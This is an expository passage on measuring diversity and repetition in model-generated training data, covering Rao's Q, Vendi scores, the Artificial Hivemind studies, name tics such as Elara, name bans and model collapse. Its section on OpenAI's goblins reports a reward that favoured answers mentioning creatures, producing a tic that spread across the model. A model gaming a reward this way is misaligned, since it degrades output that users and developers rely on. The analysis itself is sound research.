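Both rankings are valid, but they suit different purposes. B is better for someone who wants two users to get different metaphors, because two answers from A are both about rivers 36% of the time. A is better for a developer who wants a student model to have seen unusual metaphors. If B's five comparisons were all bodies of water, with a similarity of 0.8 between any two, B's Rao value would fall to 0.16 and its Vendi score would fall from 5 to 1.9, making A more diverse on both measures.

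Friedman and Dieng point out two weaknesses of average dissimilarity (Rao's $Q$). First, it hardly changes once a dataset is fairly diverse. With $N$ equally common and completely different types, $Q = 1 - 1/N$, so going from 50 types to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99, while the Vendi score doubles. Second, it can miss associations between features. For example, a set of stories might have equal numbers of women and men, and equal numbers of doctors and lawyers. Two characters have similarity 1 if they share both sex and job, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. If all four combinations are equally common, $Q$ is 0.5 and the Vendi score is 2.83. If every doctor is a man and every lawyer is a woman, $Q$ is still 0.5, but the Vendi score is only 2.

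Diversity measures also disagree on real text. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics and collected 50 answers per model on each topic. Rao's value, calculated for each model and then averaged, was lowest for time, at 0.144, and highest for food, at 0.254. But time was the second most diverse topic by effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the embeddings' covariance eigenvalues and reflects how many directions the answers spread in. Most answers about time were close to the river metaphor, but their small differences from it pointed in many directions.

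Su and colleagues tested how well 21 such scores, all based on embeddings, track each component of diversity. They built sequences of five datasets, with 10,000 items each, in which only one component changed. For variety, the number of categories rose from 10 to 50. For disparity, every dataset had 50 categories, but these came from a growing number of broader groups. A good measure should rank the five datasets correctly. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than several alternatives on all three components. Graph entropy, which is computed from a graph linking the embeddings, did best overall. Disparity was the hardest component to detect, and changes were harder to detect in real text than in simulated data.

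Diversity scores do not measure quality. Random strings of letters can score very well because they have little in common with one another. Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting a quality measure alongside their diversity score.

### Within one model, between models and in the pool

A developer who uses several teacher models needs to know where the variety in their combined output comes from. Suppose two models write 100 metaphors each. In the first case, each model writes 50 about rivers and 50 about thieves. In the second, one model writes only about rivers and the other only about thieves. The pooled metaphors are half about rivers and half about thieves in both cases, but in the second case neither model varies its subject, and dropping either one would remove one of the two subjects.

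Ecologists distinguish the diversity within each group (alpha), the diversity between groups (beta) and the diversity of the pool (gamma). Rao's measure with cosine dissimilarity splits exactly into these parts, provided that every model contributes equally many answers and the embeddings all have length one:

$$Q_\gamma = Q_\alpha + Q_\beta.$$

Here $Q_\alpha$ is the average value within a model and $Q_\beta$ is the variance of the models' average embeddings. If river and thief metaphors are completely different, both pools above have $Q_\gamma = 0.5$. All of this diversity is within models in the first pool and between models in the second.

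In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, $Q_\alpha$ averages 0.19 over the twelve topics and $Q_\gamma$ averages 0.34. Differences between models therefore account for about 44% of the pooled diversity. Some of that share comes from length and style rather than ideas, because a few models listed several metaphors and the rest usually gave one.

The same split works with prompts as the groups. A dataset with one answer to each of 10,000 different prompts can have a diverse pool even if the teacher would give almost the same answer to any one prompt every time. The auditor has to sample several answers per prompt to find out whether it would.

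### Counting duplicates

Estimating collision probability does not require a list of types. A person or a model only has to decide whether two items match. If $m$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs in a random sample match, then

$$\hat C = \frac{m}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

A small sample can reveal a lot because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. For example, 23 people form 253 pairs, which gives an even chance that two of them share a birthday. Arora and Zhang applied this idea in a 2018 "birthday test" to estimate how many different images a generator could produce. Friedman and Dieng note that the test required someone to inspect some of the samples by hand.

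Suppose a reader draws 200 stories from a dataset of 100,000 and finds ten pairs with the same plot. The 200 stories form 19,900 pairs, so the collision probability is about one in 2,000 and the effective number of plots is about 2,000. If the plots were equally common, each would appear about 50 times in the dataset. With only ten matches, chance could make the estimate of 2,000 plots wrong by a factor of two.

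Two inequalities show what duplicates can establish. With $N$ types and a largest share of $p_{\max}$,

$$\frac{1}{N} \le C \le p_{\max}.$$

The left side means that the dataset has at least $1/C$ types. A sample without duplicates also gives a lower limit on the number of types. If a dataset had fewer than about 6,600 plots, 200 random stories would all have different plots less than 5% of the time, no matter how common each plot was.

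Duplicates show concentration, but they don't put an upper limit on the number of types. A plot with a 2% share would probably turn up at least twice among 200 stories even if every other story in the dataset had a unique plot. The share of the most common type must be at least $C$ and at most $\sqrt{C}$. For the ten metaphors, these limits are 0.44 and 0.66, and the river's actual share is 0.6.

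The number of duplicates a reader finds depends on what counts as a match. Long answers are rarely identical, and a reader who matches stories by genre will find many more duplicates than one who matches by plot.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known claim about narrowness in generated text comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail, 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They compared embeddings of the answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help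 page, two Qwen models gave identical answers.

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method its developers had presented as a way to increase variety. They report that 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% above 0.8. In their main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. A two-dimensional plot of the embeddings appeared to show two clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver".

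How much a similarity of 0.8 matters depends on the null, the value the statistic would take if the models were not repeating ideas. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with random pairs of answers, which had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this comparison with answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models, and found a median of about 0.11. But the answers in each pair responded to different prompts, so one might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Answers to the same prompt will be more similar than that if they stay on topic, however original their ideas.

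Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same prompt that used different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified the ideas both by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label each answer from its text.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | not given | about 0.05% |
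| Same prompt, different ideas by clustering (50 prompts) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by labels (15 prompts) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, same model, min-p sampling (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 81% | 61.2% |

Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 thus comes from answering the same prompt in a similar format, which responses can do without sharing an idea. Similarity above 0.8 is still two to three times as common in the original results as among pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2% as a share of pairs, but their figures for ordinary sampling count prompts by average similarity. If the min-p figures do the same, this ratio is only rough.

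The stricter null also has limits. The clustering uses the same embeddings as the similarity scores, so it is partly circular. The labels avoid this, but a labeller who divides ideas too finely will count two versions of one idea as different and raise the null. All the answers also come from models, so the null includes any style that models share within a topic. Even with good labels, cosine similarity was only a modest guide to whether two answers shared an idea. About 73% of the time, a pair that shared an idea had a higher similarity than a pair that did not.

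#### The river

Models' metaphors for time concentrate on one dominant metaphor, with a long tail of rare ones, rather than on two clusters as had been claimed. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each of their 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Among 2,150 answers from the original 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

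The effective number of metaphors depends heavily on whether answers that list several are included. It is 6.23 over all mentions in the 750 answers, but 1.86 among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% of which used the river. Most of the apparent variety came from five of the 15 models, which often listed several metaphors.

Answers about time also vary unusually little. When a language model labelled the main idea of 100 answers on each topic, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 23% of those about nature.

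Jiang and colleagues did not ask people to answer the same prompts. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so it might dominate human answers too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from crowdworkers but did not use it because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

Another of the original statistics lacks a null baseline. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt from 25 models and took the 50 most similar. They found that these came from about eight different models on average, and interpreted this as strong convergence. The number would be one if only a single model could produce such a cluster, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the 50 answers were drawn at random. Nobody has measured what it would be for 25 truly varied writers.

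Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence neither establishes nor rules out a hivemind. They reproduced the high similarity between responses from the same model, which averaged 0.805 in newer models. The dominance of the river metaphor and the excess similarity over pairs with different ideas also held up. A revised version of the original paper describes the comparison between different prompts as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

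### A comparison with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provides a human baseline, though not for the original prompts. The researchers used 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, with about three human answers per prompt. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 open-weight models and compared the average similarity of model answers with that of human answers to the same prompt.

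| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, since nobody asked the same person to answer 50 times. That gap is 0.093, less than half the gap between one model and several people. Different models were more alike than different people in all 13 languages except Basque. The comparison between one model and many people is also relevant to a developer with a single teacher model, because that model replaces many writers.

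The gap between repeated answers from one model and answers from different people appeared with three embedding models and with a measure that uses no embeddings, the overlap between the answers' sets of four-character sequences. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed this gap. However, Davey and colleagues report the fairest comparison, between different models, with only one embedding model and no control for length.

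A diversity score needs a quality check. The smallest Gemma model, for example, appeared very diverse in Japanese and Basque because its answers had broken down into incoherent text. In general, models that translated better into a language wrote less varied text in it, and this held after Davey and colleagues removed the cases where models often answered in the wrong language. If the association is causal, choosing a more capable teacher could make a dataset less varied, but the study only observed existing models, so it can't establish causation.

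### Proposed causes

Preference training is a leading suspect. In this stage, a model learns to produce answers that people or a reward model prefer. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Robert Kirk and others that found lower output diversity after reinforcement learning from human feedback than after supervised fine-tuning. The standard theory of this training predicts such narrowing. Developers usually reward good answers while penalising the model for moving away from its starting probabilities $\pi_0$. With $r(y)$ the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

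$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects. When $\beta$ is 0.1 and two answers start out equally likely, a reward that is 0.2 higher gives one answer 88% of the probability.

Favouring one answer is harmless if that answer really is better. Jiang and colleagues tested whether reward models can tell when two answers are about equally good. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores correlated less with the average ratings among answers of similar quality. They conclude that training on such scores would make a model favour one of several equally good answers. The drop in correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because removing the very good and very bad answers lowers the correlation for almost any noisy measure.

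Human raters may themselves prefer typical text. Suppose that raters give familiar answers a small bonus, proportional to the logarithm of the starting probability, $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$. Between answers of equal quality, the formula above then becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta$, training squares the starting probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. For the ten metaphors, the river's share would rise from 60% to 82% and the effective number of types would fall from 2.59 to 1.82, even though nobody thought rivers made better metaphors. The calculation shows that a preference for typical answers could narrow output, but it doesn't show that raters have this preference. Jiang and colleagues compared human ratings with the probabilities that language models assigned to the answers, but they were studying calibration and did not separate typicality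 from quality.

Prompt templates affect datasets more directly, because developers often generate thousands of examples by inserting different words into the same instructions. Under the stricter null, even different ideas have a similarity of about 0.7 when they answer the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five other wordings of the metaphor prompt, and found that better wording clearly varies the text but may not add many ideas. The most effective wording, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the pool's effective rank from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the proportion it could not classify roughly doubled.

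Models may also be alike because they trained on similar text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies converge because they share data sources or trained on other models' output, but they did not test either explanation. An informative experiment would measure a single model's answers to the same prompts after pre-training and after each later training stage. Jiang and colleagues plan work of this kind.

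Filtering can narrow a dataset even when the teacher's output is varied. Most pipelines in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai et al., 2024) filter for quality, and a filter that prefers conventional answers will remove unusual ones first. Repeated character names and stock phrases can arise in the same ways, and the loss of diversity can compound when each new model trains on the last one's output.

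### Effects on the student

Havrilla and colleagues conclude from their survey that quality matters most for performance on tasks like those in the training data, while diversity matters most for performance on unfamiliar tasks. A model trained on 10,000 correct problems about shopping might do well on another shopping problem and fail when the same arithmetic appears in a question about train times. Su and colleagues cite studies in which more diverse data improved performance on a range of tasks, and others in which diversity made up for a smaller dataset.

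These findings support a general preference for varied data but don't give a target score. Havrilla and colleagues found that the measure that best predicts performance depends on the setting, and that few studies directly compare methods of generating data. Datasets from different methods usually differ in quality, difficulty and topic as well as diversity, so if one produces a better student model, diversity may not be the reason. A cleaner test would keep size, topics and quality constant and vary only the number of types, their evenness or their disparity.

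Quality and diversity often trade off. A stricter filter removes more mistakes but also more unusual examples. The best compromise depends on what the student model will do. If it will only answer shopping problems, a narrow and accurate dataset may be enough.

The kind of variety a dataset needs also depends on the prompt. When a question has one right answer, its wording and the steps of the solution can still vary. For open-ended prompts, the answers themselves have to vary. Fine-tuning pushes a student model towards the proportions of answers in its data, so adding thousands of unrelated prompts does not make up for a prompt whose answers are mostly rivers.

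Developers often use several teachers to increase diversity, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this may add less variety than expected, because different models often give similar answers. In Davey and colleagues' data, switching models lowered the average similarity from 0.857 to 0.750, so a second teacher adds some variety, but the answers were still less varied than those from different people.

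## Repeated words, names and phrases

A dataset can have a good diversity score and still use the same name in many examples. Suppose a teacher model writes 10,000 stories with different plots and calls the heroine Elara in 1,500 of them. The name takes up only a few tokens in a story of several hundred words, so it hardly changes an embedding of the whole text. To detect the repetition, someone has to count the names and know how often people would use them.

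The name Elara is harmless in any one of the 1,500 stories, but it becomes a problem when it recurs too often. If it appears in 15% of stories, someone who asks for ten has about a 46% chance of seeing the name at least twice. If it appears in 0.1%, the chance is about one in 22,000. A student model trained on the stories will tend to learn the 15% rate too.

A tic is therefore an excess rate over a reference. If $r_g(w)$ is the rate of a pattern $w$ in the generated text and $r_0(w)$ is its rate in the reference, the excess can be a ratio or a difference:

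$$\rho(w) = \frac{r_g(w)}{r_0(w)}, \qquad \Delta(w) = r_g(w) - r_0(w).$$

Overuse of a phrase can be measured by the ratio or the difference between its counts in generated text and in an equal amount of human text. If the phrase is not overused, the ratio is one and the difference is zero, apart from chance. The two measures can rank patterns very differently. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared 8 million tokens of model-written text with 8 million tokens of human text. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the model-written text and 870 times in the human text, a ratio of only 3.2 but a difference of 1,917. A word that appeared 100 times in the generated text and once in the human text would have a ratio of 100 but a difference of only 99.

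The unit of counting can also change which name ranks as more common. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models. Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories and Mara in 16.7%, but Mara had the higher count per million words (5,200, compared with 2,428 for Elias) because the stories that included the name repeated it more. Counting stories is the better way to measure how often the same character will turn up.

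A high count alone is weak evidence of a problem, because some repetition is useful, such as "preheat the oven" in recipes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and recommend comparing counts against reference text with a similar purpose and audience. They also suggest looking for candidate tics in one sample and testing them in another. The second sample helps because, among 200,000 words checked, some will have high counts by chance.

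### Model fiction against human text

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) calculated the ratio $\rho$ for fiction. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from Reddit writing prompts. They then compared the frequencies of single words and two- and three-word sequences with those in human text, dropping common words such as "the" from the sequences. In the output of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in the human text. "Heart hammered ribs", from sentences like "her heart hammered against her ribs", was 1,192 times as frequent. The construction "It's not X, it's Y" was 6.3 times as frequent in the output of some models as in human text.

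The ratio for Elara is so large partly because people rarely use the name, so almost any use of it in generated text gives a huge ratio. A word that never occurs in the reference text has no ratio, because the denominator is zero, and Paech and colleagues put such words on a separate list. They also counted a pattern only if it occurred in answers to at least three different prompts, so that a name repeated within a single story would not count as a tic.

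Their reference for single words is less convincing because it is wordfreq, a list of word frequencies in general use rather than in fiction. Paech and colleagues listed the 120 most over-represented words for each of 67 models. "Flickered" was on 98.5% of the lists, and "muttered", "grinned" and "nodded" were on more than 70%. Human novelists also use words like "muttered" and "nodded" more than journalists do, so some of this excess comes from the genre. The reference for longer sequences was fairer, because it was human fiction from Reddit and from the out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg. By that comparison, "voice barely whisper" was among the top 40 three-word sequences for 68.7% of the models.

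The lists were similar within a model family but differed between families, and classifiers can use this pattern to identify which model wrote a text. A developer who uses several teacher models therefore needs a list for each.

The reference can also be the same kind of writing from before chatbots existed. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Dmitry Kobak and others of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Kobak's group used words whose frequency suddenly rose above the earlier trend to estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. Because this method estimates a rate for the whole collection, it can't show who wrote any one abstract. Wu and colleagues also warn that there are few comparable measurements of the newest models, so lists from 2025 may include habits that current teachers have lost or omit new ones.

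### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented verbal tic in a commercial model is the overuse of the word "goblin". After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include both words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

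The first measurement happened because one person had noticed the words and asked. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics only in a later investigation. Even the goblin figure caused little concern, since a word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare. The company also admits that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming.

With GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI broke the count down by the personality that users had selected. One option, called Nerdy, told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The ratio between the rate of mentions in Nerdy responses and the rate in all the others is

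$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78.$$

The instructions explain some of this, since a playful mentor might well mention goblins. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI took answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the answers with those words.

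If the reward had no tendency to favour answers with creature words, the share should be about half. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 out of 21), and even with only 21, chance alone would produce 16 or more about 1% of the time, provided that the datasets are independent. The figure measures how often the reward favoured these answers, but not by how much. It also doesn't show that the words themselves raised the reward, because answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was for playfulness.

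OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For example, if the rate with the instructions had risen from 1% to 3%, a rate of 0.01% without them would have risen to nearly 0.03%. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the behaviour transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model. That seems likely, but something else in the training could have raised both rates, so a training run without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test.

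OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which answers generated during reinforcement learning, including ones that mention goblins, can become fine-tuning data for the next model. When the company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". A keyword search before training could have found them, but only if someone had known which words to search for.

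OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, never to mention goblins or similar creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reported that LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous models, ran GPT-5.5 without this instruction and confirmed that it mentioned them too often. The instruction changes what Codex users see but doesn't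 change the model itself. A developer who used GPT-5.5 as a teacher model without the instruction could therefore have collected answers with too many mentions of goblins.

Filtering the data is a more thorough fix, but it requires judgment about each word. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that removed every suspect animal name would also have removed useful text about frogs.

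### How selection multiplies a tic

A tic doesn't need an enthusiastic judge in order to spread. Suppose a share $x$ of the candidate items contain it, and a reviewer accepts 90% of those and 80% of the rest. The odds of the tic are the number of items with it divided by the number without it, and among the accepted items they become

$$\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \frac{0.9}{0.8}\cdot\frac{x}{1-x} = 1.125\cdot\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

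One round of selection hardly matters. Ten rounds multiply the odds by $1.125^{10}$, or about 3.2.

| Rounds of selection | Share that starts at 1% | Share that starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 22% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 31% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 45% |
| 20 | 9.6% | 73% |

If the rounds were ten filters in one pipeline, 35% of the items with the tic would pass all ten, compared with 11% of the others. The rounds could also be generations of models, each trained on the accepted output of the previous generation.

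The calculation assumes that the two acceptance rates stay the same and that the dataset is large enough to ignore chance. For successive filters, it also assumes that passing one filter doesn't change an item's chances at the next. Ten copies of the same filter would violate this assumption, because an item that passed the first would pass them all. For successive models, it assumes that each model reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly and that nobody adds other text. Adding human writing would dilute the tic. A model that exaggerates the most common patterns in its data would speed up the tic's growth once it was common, and a reviewer who tired of the tic and began to favor items without it would reverse that growth.

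The reason for the gap between 90% and 80% doesn't matter. The reviewer may like the word itself, or may like cheerful answers, which happen to contain it more often. Likewise, the uncertainty about what exactly the Nerdy reward favoured makes little difference to the outcome, because answers with goblins in them got higher scores either way.

Some common methods apply much stronger selection than this. For example, a developer might generate eight answers to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one. If 1% of answers contain the tic and the judge favors it only when answers are otherwise equal, $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%, of the winners contain it after one round. In reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$, the earlier formula for the best policy implies that a reward advantage of only 0.012 multiplies the odds of the tic by 1.125.

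A developer can measure the multiplier by counting the word before and after the filter, but only with enough data. Among 2,000 candidates with a 1% tic, the filter would accept about 18 of the 20 items that contain it, compared with 16 at the general acceptance rate, and chance often produces a difference of two. Among 20,000 candidates, it would accept about 180 of 200 instead of 160, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The developer needs to keep the rejected items, or at least count the words in them before deleting them.

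### Tracing Elias to the training data

Hamilton and Mimno investigated where the words that models repeat across stories come from. They gave five nearly identical prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from Ai2, and collected 1,000 answers to each prompt from each model. Another model extracted the characters' names, their professions and the settings, and a statistical procedure picked out the smallest set of words that dominated each category. This produced eleven words, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and 56% of Claude's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

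The four models' stories had lighthouses in common more than names. "Elias" appeared more than 10,000 times per million words in Gemini's stories but only nine times per million in Claude's. GPT-5.4-Mini tended to use "Mara", and OLMo tended to use "Elara".

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for a body of text in which these words are equally common. The words were much rarer in 2,700 contemporary English-language novels, 272,600 stories from a Reddit writing forum, and the web text used to pre-train OLMo 3, whose training data is public. They next searched OLMo 3's post-training data. To find the stories in it, they had a language model label 200,000 passages as fiction or not, and trained a small, fast classifier on those labels. The classifier found 78,958 stories, of which 3,053, or about 3.9%, matched a search for the eleven words.

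The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | Stories written by OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 108 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| mayor | 28 | 27.4 | 272 |

Elara and Elias were thus already more common in the training stories than in published novels, and the model used them far more often still. The words were also more common in the later stages of post-training, appearing in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for preference training, and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning.

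Hamilton and Mimno matched words and did not retrain the model without the 3,053 stories, so they can't say whether removing those stories would stop the model writing about Elias. Murray and colleagues did run that kind of test for Tülu 3's false denials. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, whose own study of names comes next, call Hamilton and Mimno's result an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents, which is more than Hamilton and Mimno claim. A story counts as a match if it contains any of the eleven words, which include "mayor" and "baker", so probably far fewer than 3,053 are about Elias or a lighthouse. In a test on equal amounts of fiction and non-fiction, a quarter of the passages the classifier labelled fiction were non-fiction.

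Hamilton and Mimno speculate that so few stories could have such a large effect because post-training teaches a model to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which they found in many of the training stories. That would leave inoffensive fiction, such as stories about lighthouse keepers. Hamilton and Mimno leave this for future work.

Selection is another possible cause. Preference training uses pairs of accepted and rejected answers to teach the model to favour whatever is more common in the accepted ones. Hamilton and Mimno could not detect this effect because they counted words only in the accepted answers. If the rejected answers contain just as many lighthouses, the pairs do not directly train the model to favour lighthouses. If they contain fewer, training could consistently favour the word even if it is rare.

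A third explanation, which doesn't require amplification, is that the repeated words are concentrated in training stories written for vague prompts. Suppose 1,000 training stories answer prompts as vague as "Write a story" and 400 of them feature a lighthouse, while 78,000 others answer specific requests and almost never do. About 0.5% of all the stories would then feature a lighthouse, but a student that fitted the data perfectly would still put one in 40% of its answers to "Write a story". These numbers are invented, but Hamilton and Mimno did find that the matching stories were particularly concentrated in generic fiction. Counting the words separately for vague and specific prompts would be an easy way to test this explanation. The difference between prompts also weakens the comparison with human writing, because Reddit's writers were responding to all sorts of prompts, novelists were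 responding to none, and the researchers didn't ask anyone simply to write a story.

### Banned names and their replacements

A developer who knows which words a model overuses can try banning them. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this on 20 models, some of them variants of one another, and 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five pictured or listed things in a fixed order. The researchers measured repetition by collision probability, the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name. It averaged 7.3% in the models' ordinary stories, about what 14 equally common names would give. In French, Leo was the most popular name for both generated characters and real babies, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and 0.7% of births.

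They then split the collisions by whether the name was known or new. A name counted as known if at least 2% of the characters in that model's ordinary stories had it, and as new otherwise.

| Method | Collisions on known names | Collisions on new names |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | about 0.3% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Second model that reviews names against a running count | 0.2% | 0.8% |
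| Choice among candidate names with a running count | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Under the ban, the models nearly stopped using the familiar names but overused new ones instead. Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock. A version of Gemma already trained with Paech and colleagues' method to avoid its overused words and phrases used the name Fitzwilliam 51 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

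They also write that the new names concentrate just as heavily as the old, which overstates their result. The ban removed about 6.8 percentage points of collisions on known names and added about 1.2 on new ones, so total repetition fell by more than three quarters. The ban worked, but an auditor who counted only the 20 banned names would report near-perfect success and miss new names such as Hemlock. To catch such replacements, Paech and colleagues generate new text after the first ban and recompute the list of over-represented patterns.

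The ban also made real first names less common. In the English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%, and in German the share of names found in a local register fell from 43% to 9%. The models often invented names instead. Llama 3.3 70B rarely names its characters, but when given the list of banned names it named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its collision probability rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. With a vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names, average repetition also rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

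In the method that did best, the model writes a story with placeholders for the characters, then proposes five sets of names and a probability for each. A program checks how often each name has already appeared, both in the model's ordinary stories and in the current run, and rejects any set containing a name above 2%. If every set fails, it picks the least repetitive one. This method reduced the collision probability to 0.4% and kept the share of real names much closer to normal than the ban did, but it used 3.3 times as many tokens as usual.

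Most of the improvement came from asking for several sets of names, which cut repetition by 89% even without a tally. But without a tally, the most common name stayed the same. In one run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, Elara was the most common name throughout, at 9% to 12% of characters, because the model chose names for each story with no record of the others. With the tally, the program displaced Elara during the run, and Kaelen became the most common name at 4% to 6%.

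Even the winning method could shift repetition from full names to first names. About 40% of its names had two parts, and the main analysis counted Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. When only first names were counted, the collision probability was 1.0%, barely better than the reviewing model's 1.1%.

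## Drift when models train on the output of models

In recursive training, text written by one model trains the next model, whose output then trains another. The goblin loop at OpenAI is an example, driven by a reward for playful answers. Successive datasets can also lose variety when no one favours particular kinds of output, because every finite sample leaves some things out by chance, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover them.

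Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called the result model collapse and defined it as a degenerative process in which models' output pollutes the training data of later generations. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare kinds of example in the tail of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. Other researchers define collapse by rising error, and this difference in definition explains much of the disagreement about whether collapse happens.

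### A bell curve and a rare type

The simplest model that can collapse is a bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance. A researcher fits one to 100 measurements, draws 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, throws the measurements away, fits a second curve to the new numbers, and carries on in the same way. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It measures spread around the sample's own mean, which is closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean is, so the estimated variance comes out slightly too small on average. With $n$ numbers per generation, the expected variance after $t$ fits is

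$$E[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2.$$

For $n = 100$, the variance shrinks by 1% a generation, to 37% of its original value after 100 generations. If the mean stayed in place, the chance of a measurement at least three of the original standard deviations away from it would fall from about one in 370 to one in 1.4 million.

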